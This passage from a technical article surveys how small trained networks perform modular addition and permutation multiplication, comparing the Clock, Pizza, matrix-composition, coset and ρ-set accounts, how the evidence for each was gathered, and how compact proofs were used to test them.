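4. The output weights compare the result with each candidate answer, which gives logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, the average of 2 and 3 lies in the direction of 2:30, and the average of 10 and 7 lies in the direction of 8:30. Both pairs add up to 5, since 10 + 7 = 17, which is 5 o'clock. The averages for any given sum all lie on one line through the center, and the points closer to that line than to any other sum's line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since twice 2.5 is 5 and twice 8.5 is 17.

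ReLU neurons can do the doubling because two of them can compute an absolute value, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The simplest version of the circuit maps the average (x, y) to the point (|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2). For 2 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.93), which maps to (−0.68, 0.35). That point lies at 153 degrees, and the nearest hour is 5, at 150 degrees. Trained networks use more elaborate versions, and one that Zhong and colleagues traced weight by weight used 44 neurons for a single circle.

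The Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by the length of the average, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. At frequency 1 on the 12-hour clock, the algorithms score the right answer as follows:

| Pair | Right answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit | Pizza's lead over the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
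| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the center. The average of 2 and 8 is also the center, although their sum is different. Since the center has no direction, Pizza gives all twelve answers a logit of zero.

### How Pizza networks handle opposite pairs

Adding more circles partly solves this, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The 12-hour clock is an exception. Every odd frequency puts 1 and 7 opposite each other, and every even frequency puts 8 and 2 at the same point, so the algorithm cannot tell whether 1 + 7 is 8 or 2. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, though some pairs come close.

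Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, so that frequency contributes only 0.03 to the right answer's logit. Frequencies 3 and 44 contribute 0.53 and 0.34. If the three circles have equal weight, the right answer gets 0.90 and the best wrong answer gets 0.82, so the network still answers correctly.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much Model A depends on having several circles by keeping only one or three in its embedding and deleting everything else. With one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, it got 91.4%. Model B, a transformer with ordinary attention that they classed as a Clock network, got 100% with three circles.

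Model A also has three smaller circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Doubling the frequency turns a half-circle gap into a full turn, so opposite numbers land on the same point. The output weights for an accompanying pizza are waves at the original frequency with their sign reversed, and its contribution to the logit is

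−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle for the main circle. For 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, this gives the right answer a logit of 1 where the main pizza gives 0. An accompanying pizza of equal weight would create a new problem, since it would cancel the main one whenever a and b are the same number. At half the weight, the combined logits for the pairs in the table are 0.53, 0.69 and 0.50, and the right answer wins each time. For any pair of numbers, the combined logit of the right answer is between 0.50 and 0.75.

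Removing the accompanying pizzas from the finished Model A only lowers its accuracy to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these pizzas form early in training to compensate for the opposite pairs and that weight decay then shrinks them. In a similar network after 600 rounds of training, removing one accompanying pizza lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

### Telling Clock and Pizza apart

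Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the two algorithms into two measurements that a program can make on any trained network.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the network's output responds to changes in the two embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to a number's embedding gives the logit's rate of change with each entry of the embedding. The program computes this gradient for a and for b, takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and averages the cosines over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza first averages the embeddings, so a change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's, and the measure is 100%. In Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. For the exact Clock logit at one frequency, the angle between the two gradients equals the angle between a and b on the circle, so the cosines average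 to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance tests whether the right answer's logit depends on how far apart a and b are. The program groups all pairs by the difference between a and b, computes the standard deviation of the right answer's logit in each group, and divides the average of these by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on the distance, it does not vary within a group, and the result is 0. If distance makes no difference, the logit varies about as much within each group as over all pairs, and the result is near 1. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock. A perfect Clock would give every right answer the same logit, making the ratio zero divided by zero, so the result for a Clock network depends on that network's imperfections.

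| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | ordinary |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements clearly show that Model A is the Pizza network. It is less certain that Model B is a Clock network. Its gradient symmetricity rules out a pure Pizza network but is well above zero, the value the exact Clock logit would give.

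Zhong and colleagues also compared the formulas directly with Model A's logits. When they isolated each of the model's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well, despite being the wrong one, because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, unless the other formulas fit worse. Nanda and colleagues reported that Clock logits explained 95% of the variation in their main run, but in January 2023 they had no Pizza formula to compare with.

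Zhong and colleagues made the highest grade of claim about Model A, that it uses Pizza. They also studied when training produces each algorithm by varying a setting they call the attention rate, which runs from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. Networks mostly learned Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width adds more capability to the layers of neurons than to attention. After several tries, they found a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual size, that both measures classed as a Pizza. They also suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles that work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

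### Doubling an angle by numerical integration (2024)

To check step 3 of Pizza, Zhong and colleagues ran the neurons on every possible input and confirmed that the angle came out doubled. Yip and colleagues argue that this check treats the layer of neurons as a black box. They set out to explain how a trained layer doubles the angle, studying constant-attention transformers that have 512 neurons and add modulo 59.

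In their main network, nearly every neuron has one dominant frequency, and it is the same for the neuron's input and output weights. Each neuron also has a phase, φ, and the phase of its output wave is almost exactly twice that of its input wave. Apart from the factor for the distance between a and b, a neuron contributes

max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. The phases of the neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron, a method called numerical integration. The exact area, with φ running once around the circle, is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the Clock logit times a constant, and multiplying it by the distance factor gives the Pizza logit.

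Yip and colleagues tested this account by bounding its error. When they checked every input, the sum over neurons differed from the exact area by 3% to 5% for the four frequencies in the main network. They also proved from the weights alone, without checking each input, that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100% shows that the account captures something about the layer. The gap between the measured errors and these bounds shows how much of the layer's accuracy the account leaves unexplained, and Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why the rectangles fit so well.

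They repeated the analysis on 150 more seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and in 78 of those 100 the output phases closely followed the doubling rule at every main frequency. The phases were roughly evenly spread in only 54 of the 100. There is good evidence that some trained networks double angles this way, but the account does not fit every network with this design. It fills in one of Pizza's steps rather than competing with Pizza.

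Yip and colleagues compared the whole network's logits with the two formulas. Clock explained 98% of the variation and Pizza only 86%, although this was supposed to be a Pizza network. The cause was a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. They calculated that its effect on the logits is a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the formula for an accompanying pizza. Adding it evens out the logits. In the half-weight example above, the right answer's logit varies only between 0.50 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, so the total looks much more like Clock. When they considered only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, Pizza explained 99% and Clock 85%.

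So fitting a formula to the final logits would have assigned this network to the wrong catalog entry. In Model A, by contrast, the whole network's logits do depend strongly on distance. Weight decay may explain the difference, since Zhong and colleagues used 200 times as much and expect it to shrink the accompanying pizzas.

### Networks that no entry describes

Clock and Pizza both start from numbers on circles, but most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained did not pass their test for circles. The test measures how closely a wave of a single frequency matches each of the first four principal components of a network's embeddings, which are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They counted a network as circular if the average match was at least 99.5%. The pass rate was 34.31% for one-layer transformers, and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for networks with two, three and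 four layers. Zhong and colleagues had already removed the runs that fell short of 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so low accuracy does not explain the failures.

Some of the other embeddings formed a line, and others formed looping curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future study and omitted them from their main maps of where Clock and Pizza occur. The 2023 catalog therefore had no entry to test for most of the networks in the sample. Training can produce embeddings other than a plain circle, but the shape of an embedding does not by itself specify an algorithm.

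The test may exaggerate the gap. Principal components are ordered by size, not frequency, so when two circles are about equally large, one component can mix waves from both. Plotting one frequency against another gives a looping curve, even if the network stores its numbers on ordinary circles. Fourier analysis avoids this problem by separating the frequencies. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* uses Fourier analysis because it reveals circles better than principal components do, and McCracken and colleagues use it to find the frequencies each neuron has learned.

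Hidden circles cannot explain every case, however. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained very small constant-attention networks with modulus 17. Each embedding has only two dimensions, so a plot shows all of it and there is no room for a second circle. Across four settings of weight decay with 100 seeds each, circles formed in 0, 1, 12 and 18 runs. Most of the others tended toward a grid, in which the numbers are spaced so that pairs with the same sum land close together. The networks did poorly on held-out pairs, though. The circular ones averaged 60% to 77% accuracy and the rest 18% to 52%, so the grids are not another accurate algorithm.

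Even a network with clear circles may not run either algorithm. Zhong and colleagues tried joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them. In a circular network of this kind, they found a logit pattern similar but not identical to Clock's, which they also left unexplained.

Some recent papers describe modular addition as more settled than this. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, call the circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" and cite Zhong and colleagues among the studies that found it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the algorithm for modular addition as "fully reverse-engineered". Both descriptions fit the networks Nanda and colleagues examined better than those Zhong and colleagues trained. Even with a single layer, about two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed the test for circles.

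## Three accounts of the networks that multiply permutations

Three teams trained networks of the same design on the same permutation task and reported three different algorithms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reported that the networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that they sort permutations into cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both earlier papers had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together, and it proposed a third algorithm.

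All three teams worked mainly on S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to name their product ab, which here means doing b first and then a. It has one layer of neurons, usually 128, and no attention. Because order matters, each neuron has separate weights for the left and right inputs:

logit(c) = bias(c) + sum over all neurons m of out_m(c) × max(0, left_m(a) + right_m(b))

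The bias is a number that the network adds to an answer's logit whatever the inputs are.

### Permutations as matrices

A representation of a group assigns each element a square matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. On the 12-hour clock, the matrices can be rotations by 30 degrees per hour, because adding hours adds the angles.

Permutations also have a geometric form. If three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes it. For four objects, the corners are those of a regular tetrahedron and the matrices are 3 × 3. For five, they are five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart, and the matrices are 4 × 4. Mathematicians call this way of assigning matrices to permutations the standard representation.

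These representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones. An example of a representation of S5 that does split is the set of 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle a list of five numbers. Shuffling never changes a list of five equal numbers, so those lists form a one-dimensional representation, and the standard representation is the rest.

The sign representation gives each permutation a 1 × 1 matrix containing its sign, which is 1 if the permutation is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. These representations have the same role as frequencies in modular addition. Any list of 120 weights, one for each permutation, is a sum of seven parts, one for each irreducible representation.

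The algorithms also use the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The permutation that moves nothing has a trace of 4, and a swap of two objects has a trace of 2.

### Matrix composition (2023)

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group and any irreducible representation ρ:

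1. The input weights convert a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold the matrix of each candidate's inverse, c⁻¹, and the logit for c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, then ab followed by the inverse of c moves nothing, and the trace is at its maximum. In the standard representation, the logit is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. It is 4 for the right answer, 2 for an answer that differs from it by one swap, and −1 for an answer that puts every object in the wrong place.

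Clock is a special case. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace in step 3 is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit.

One of the four pieces of evidence from the main S5 network is that the traces for the sign and standard representations together explain 84.8% of the variation in its logits. No other representation contributes.

The input weights could vary in as many as 120 independent directions but vary in only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the weights are a lookup table of matrices.

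They also looked for the product's matrix in the neurons. Of the 128 neurons, 7 involve only the sign representation, 119 involve only the standard one, and 2 never respond. From the neurons' outputs, they recovered the matrix of ab in the standard representation with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

Finally, they deleted parts of the neurons' outputs. Deleting the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while deleting the parts that depend on a alone or b alone did not change the loss.

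They made similar measurements on seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds each, and concluded that all these networks use the algorithm. But the evidence for step 2 is indirect. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and the team did not work out how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices larger than 1 × 1. The matrix of ab accounts for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons' outputs. The matrices of a and b account for 76.7%, and the remaining 12.1% fits none of the three. The team guessed that this remainder is a by-product of the multiplication.

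### The sign circuit

The 1 × 1 case takes two neurons. Write s(a) for the sign of a, so that s(a) is 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, the neurons compute

neuron 1 = max(0, s(a) − s(b))

neuron 2 = max(0, s(b) − s(a))

Both have the output weight −s(c), and the bias is s(c). The logit is therefore s(c) × (1 − neuron 1 − neuron 2).

| a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Logit of even answers | Logit of odd answers |
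|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| even | odd | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The product of two permutations is even if both are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise, so the circuit always favors the correct half of the answers. One neuron would not be enough, because when neuron 1 outputs zero, the product is even in two of the three possible cases and odd in the third. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for the sign.

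The formula for neuron 1 equals ½(1 + s(a) − s(b) − s(a)s(b)). Apart from the constant, its terms are s(a), s(b) and the sign of the product, s(a)s(b), with coefficients of equal size. Chughtai and colleagues measured the same balance in their sign neurons, where each of the three terms accounts for 33.3% of the variation.

The three accounts do not conflict over the sign circuit. It multiplies 1 × 1 matrices, and it also sorts permutations into cosets, because the even permutations form a subgroup and the odd ones are its other coset. But the sign only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60, and the accounts differ on how the network finds the right one among those.

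### Coset circuits (2024)

Stander and colleagues describe neurons that each test one fact about the product ab. If a permutation is seen as moving objects among five numbered places, one such fact is whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If b moves that object to place m, and a moves whatever is in place k to place 1, then ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when m = k.

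One neuron tests this with weights that depend only on k and m:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight, if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right weight, if m is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The permutations that share a value of k form a coset, as do those that share a value of m. If k and m are equal, the two weights cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If k is 2 and m is 4, the weights add up to 4, and the neuron outputs 4. If k is 4 and m is 2, the weights add up to −4, which ReLU turns into zero, but a partner neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output. Both neurons output zero only when ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

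When the pair responds, its output weights raise the logits of all answers that do not make this move. There are 25 possible moves, one for each combination of starting place and final place. Every pair that responds raises the logit of the right answer. A wrong answer makes at least one move that ab does not make, so the pair that tests for that move does not raise its logit.

The team came across this structure in a neuron whose weights took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a 20-element subgroup. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the best match to each neuron. Their score is the sum of the variances within each coset divided by the overall variance, so a neuron whose weights are constant on every coset scores zero. Over 99.2% of the neurons in 128 S5 networks and 100 networks for permutations of six objects scored below 1. Most of these scored below 10⁻⁶, so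 the result does not depend on the lenient threshold.

Ablations showed that the networks rely on these neurons. When the team deleted every neuron that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. With a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁵, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still got every product right.

### Two readings of the same measurements

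Stander and colleagues went through the earlier evidence point by point:

| What Chughtai and colleagues reported | How Stander and colleagues read it |
|---|---|
| Traces explain most of the logits | Coset circuits produce the same correlation |
| The input weights are a lookup table of matrices | They found such a table only for the sign; the weights favor certain representations because they are constant on cosets |
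| The neurons multiply matrices | They found no evidence of this except for the sign |
| Deleting the relevant parts destroys performance | The same weights are essential to coset circuits |

Their point about the logits follows from what the trace counts. The right answer and a candidate c share one of the 25 cosets for each object that they put in the same place. The trace in the standard representation is the number of shared cosets minus one, so a network that counts shared cosets would rank the answers in the same way as one that multiplies matrices.

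The recovered matrices are ambiguous for a similar reason. The answers to the 25 yes-or-no questions, written as ones and zeros in a square, form the 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles a list according to ab. Anyone who can read those answers from the neurons can calculate the standard matrix, whether or not the network multiplied two matrices.

Matrix composition also does not predict some of the team's findings, including the coset pattern itself. The team found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset have an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons with different subgroups of the same type, such as the permutations that fix object 1 and those that fix object 2, the average is −0.2%. These neurons often share a representation, so matrix composition gives no reason to expect their correlation to be so much lower.

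Wu and colleagues also found gaps in the coset account. It requires the left and right weights to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of values do that, and some would also leave the total close to zero when the neuron should respond. It specifies little about the output weights and nothing about the bias. It also does not explain why each neuron involves a single irreducible representation, since a list of weights that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

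### Circuits built on ρ-sets (2024)

Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange them. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the permutations of three objects, and the five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions are a ρ-set for the standard representation of S5.

A ρ-set circuit has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set, so the standard representation needs 5 × 5 = 25. All the neurons share one further vector. Its dot products with the five vectors of the ρ-set give five numbers, t₁ to t₅. For the neuron with the pair (i, j), the general formula then comes down to this:

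- The left weight for a is t_k, where a moves the object in place k to place i.
- The right weight for b is −t_m, where b moves the object in place j to place m.
- The output weight for c is −4/5 if c moves the object in place j to place i, and 1/5 otherwise.

If the five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for the pair (1, 5) has the same input weights as the coset example above. The ρ-set account also requires that the neurons for all 25 pairs be present with equal strength, use the same five numbers, and have output weights of this form.

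With these additions, it is possible to calculate every logit. Let r be the permutation that undoes b, then does c, then undoes a. If c is the right answer, r moves nothing. Adding up the 25 neurons gives

logit(c) = 8 − sum over all places k of max(0, t_r(k) − t_k)

where r(k) is the place to which r moves the object in place k. The right answer gets 8. Any other answer gets less, because r must move at least one object to a place with a higher number. If r swaps places 1 and 2, the logit is 6, and if it swaps places 1 and 5, the logit is 0. Matrix composition would give these two wrong answers the same score, since each differs from the right answer by one swap. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about the logits of wrong answers, even though they agree on which answer wins.

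The logit depends on a, b and c only through r, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. The right answer's logit therefore exceeds the next highest by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

To find the circuit, the team first wrote each neuron's weights as a combination of the entries of one representation's matrices. For all the representations of S5, the coefficients could be written as a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The rows and columns fell into tight clusters, and the centers of the clusters formed ρ-sets. The team guessed how the output weights depend on the input weights by analogy with the angle-doubling neurons that Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition.

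*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that part of this structure arises in networks whose neurons square their totals, under an idealized form of training on the complete table. For any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image, with coefficients in the same column-times-row form. This gives a theoretical reason to expect individual neurons like those of Wu and colleagues. The theorem does not show that the vectors of different neurons form a ρ-set.

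### Why some representations are more common

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds can learn different representations. Over 50 seeds on S5, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They less often learned the second representation of size 4 and the two of size 5, and they never learned the one of size 6.

The second representation of size 4, called standard-sign, uses the standard representation's matrices multiplied by the permutation's sign. The team found that it gives better performance than the standard representation for the same total size of weights. Yet networks tend to learn the standard one, and the team could not say why.

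Wu and colleagues explain the preference by the number of neurons that a complete circuit needs. Odd permutations turn the five standard vectors around in standard-sign, so its smallest ρ-set contains the five vectors and their negatives. The number of neurons is the square of the number of vectors:

| Representation | Size of matrices | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
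| first of size 5 | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| standard-sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| second of size 5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| size 6 | 6 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second representation of size 5. But the subgroup that leaves one of these vectors in place has 12 elements, so the correct number is 120/12 = 10.

Networks generally learned a representation more often if it needed fewer neurons. The neuron count also explains why the representation of size 6 is missing, since it would need 400 neurons and the layer has only 128. But the count doesn't explain why networks learned the three representations in the middle of the table about equally often, even though these need from 36 to 100 neurons.

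He and colleagues found that in very wide networks, where neurons are not scarce, more neurons learn the larger representations. Random starting weights contain more of a representation with larger matrices, and training amplifies that advantage. So a preference for small circuits probably depends on the network's width. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists which representations a network learns among the open problems for mathematicians.

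### Interventions that do not single out cosets

Besides taking measurements and running ablations, Stander and colleagues altered their 128 S5 networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the networks use coset circuits. For example, the neurons should still work if all the left and right weights change sign, because matching weights still cancel. Changing the sign on only one side should stop them from canceling.

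Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and exact coset circuits are impossible. (McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets are a different proposal.) The average results were as follows:

| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
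| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The modulo 53 networks had less training, so their loss was higher from the start, but each substantial change had an effect in the same direction.

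The result of replacing ReLU with an absolute value had looked like the best evidence for cosets. In a coset circuit, ReLU discards negative totals, so a second neuron has to cover those cases. An absolute value keeps them, so each neuron becomes a perfect test by itself and the loss should fall. It fell by a factor of about five million. Stander and colleagues called this a strange property that matrix composition does not predict.

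Wu and colleagues found a more general explanation. ReLU is the average of a number and its absolute value, since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2. In a complete ρ-set circuit, the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, and only the |x|/2 parts affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value therefore doubles the circuit's logits. If a network already gives the right answers, doubling its logits makes it more confident and lowers its loss. The same would happen with any algorithm in which the x/2 parts cancel.

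The success of these interventions is weak evidence for the coset account, because they also succeed on networks that cannot work the way it describes. If they had failed, that could have been strong evidence against it.

### Turning an account into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete account would fail. They used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof uses an account of a network's mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

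Two guarantees about a network's accuracy are trivial. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but takes the most work. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no work and is always correct. A good account should allow a guarantee close to the true accuracy with little work. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves out.

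Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers with 99.92% accuracy on average. A proof that used part of their account guaranteed 95.31% on average, with about four million times less computation than trying every input. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, at best about 70%. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to assume that such errors reinforce each other at every stage, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

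For the permutation networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on its margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in favor of a wrong answer.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must get all of these right.

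In a ρ-set circuit the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so running the idealized network once completes step 2. Step 3 compares the two sets of weights. A wrong account weakens the guarantee but never makes it false.

The idealized coset network replaces each neuron's input weights with their averages over the cosets. The coset account does not specify how large the neurons' responses are or how the output weights vary, so the proof has to cover the worst case for both. The account also leaves out the biases, which are large. Wu and colleagues therefore trained separate networks without biases to test the account under more favorable conditions.

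They trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the three methods:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, so the mean of 50.4% does not describe a typical network. The times do not include finding the ρ-sets, which the team automated. The clustering step in that process was unreliable enough that they ran it several times for each network and kept the best result.

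A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence about the target network because it requires the network's own weights to be so close to a ρ-set circuit that the differences cannot change the answers. In the networks that fit, replacing all the weights with the idealized ones also lowered the loss, so what the account leaves out seems to be noise.

### The networks that do not fit

The other 45% of the networks differ from the ρ-set account in two ways. In some, the neurons do not share one vector, so each has its own version of the numbers t₁ to t₅. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck at a poor solution. In others, the neurons for some pairs of vectors are missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' neurons approximate an area with thin rectangles.

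All 100 networks nevertheless have both signatures that the earlier teams reported. Each neuron involves a single irreducible representation, and its input weights are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a list of weights has both properties exactly when it has the form that a ρ-set neuron requires. But these properties describe individual neurons, while the right answer's lead depends on the sum over all the neurons. In the coset example, a neuron's weights cancel in the right cases whichever five numbers it uses, so you couldn't tell from that neuron that its neighbors use different ones. As a result, measurements that look the same in all 100 networks identified the algorithm in only about half of them.

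A failed proof, with a guarantee of 0%, is not strong evidence against an account either, according to Wu and colleagues. The person who writes the proof has to translate an informal description into exact bounds, and some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been harsher than necessary. The coset pattern is real, and it explains part of what the neurons do. For the networks with varying vectors or missing neurons, though, the team found the departures from the ρ-set account by inspecting the weights, so the case against that account does not rest on the failed proofs.

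The departures are more common in some other groups. The ρ-set account did not fit 48% of 100 networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects. Networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects use ρ-sets such as the corners of an icosahedron, and the account did not fit 78% of them, again often because of missing pairs.

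## When two algorithms in a catalog are really one

The reports on modular addition and permutations use five names for algorithms: Clock, Pizza, matrix composition, coset circuits and ρ-set circuits. Some of these names may refer to the same algorithm. Clock is matrix composition applied to rotations, and a ρ-set circuit can contain the same neurons as a coset circuit. The length of a catalog depends on when two descriptions count as the same algorithm, and computer scientists disagree about this even for ordinary programs.

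### Euclid's two programs

The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would settle when two programs express the same one. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can do this. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others. One program divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process with the smaller number and the remainder. Another keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 21 and 6, both programs arrive at 3, the first after two divisions and the second after four subtractions.

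Repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, so the subtraction program could count as the division program with one step spelled out. But for 1,000,000 and 1, the division program finishes after one division, while the subtraction program needs 999,999 subtractions. We can treat the two as one algorithm when explaining why Euclid's method works, but not when comparing how much computing time they take.

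Translating both programs into a more basic language doesn't settle the question. A Turing machine is a minimal theoretical computer. If it writes each number as a row of strokes, it naturally divides by repeated subtraction, so the two programs become identical. Blass and colleagues add that it may be impossible to recover the algorithm an author intended from such a low-level program. A network's weights are also a low-level description, and they have no author who intended an algorithm.

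A series of small changes can also connect two quite different algorithms, with no obvious point at which one becomes the other. Pizza and Clock are nearly an example, because accompanying pizzas make a Pizza network's logits more even, like Clock's. When an accompanying pizza has a quarter of the main pizza's weight, the right answer's logit stays between 0.25 and 0.75. At half the weight, it stays between 0.50 and 0.75. Training could stop at any weight in between, and there is no particular weight at which the algorithm stops being Pizza.

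Other writers have given up on a single rule. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, by Yanofsky, calls whether two programs are essentially the same "really a subjective decision". The possible answers range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one. The title of Gurevich and Huggins's 1998 paper, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*, makes the same point. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) assumes only that there is a family of rules, each capturing sameness to some degree.

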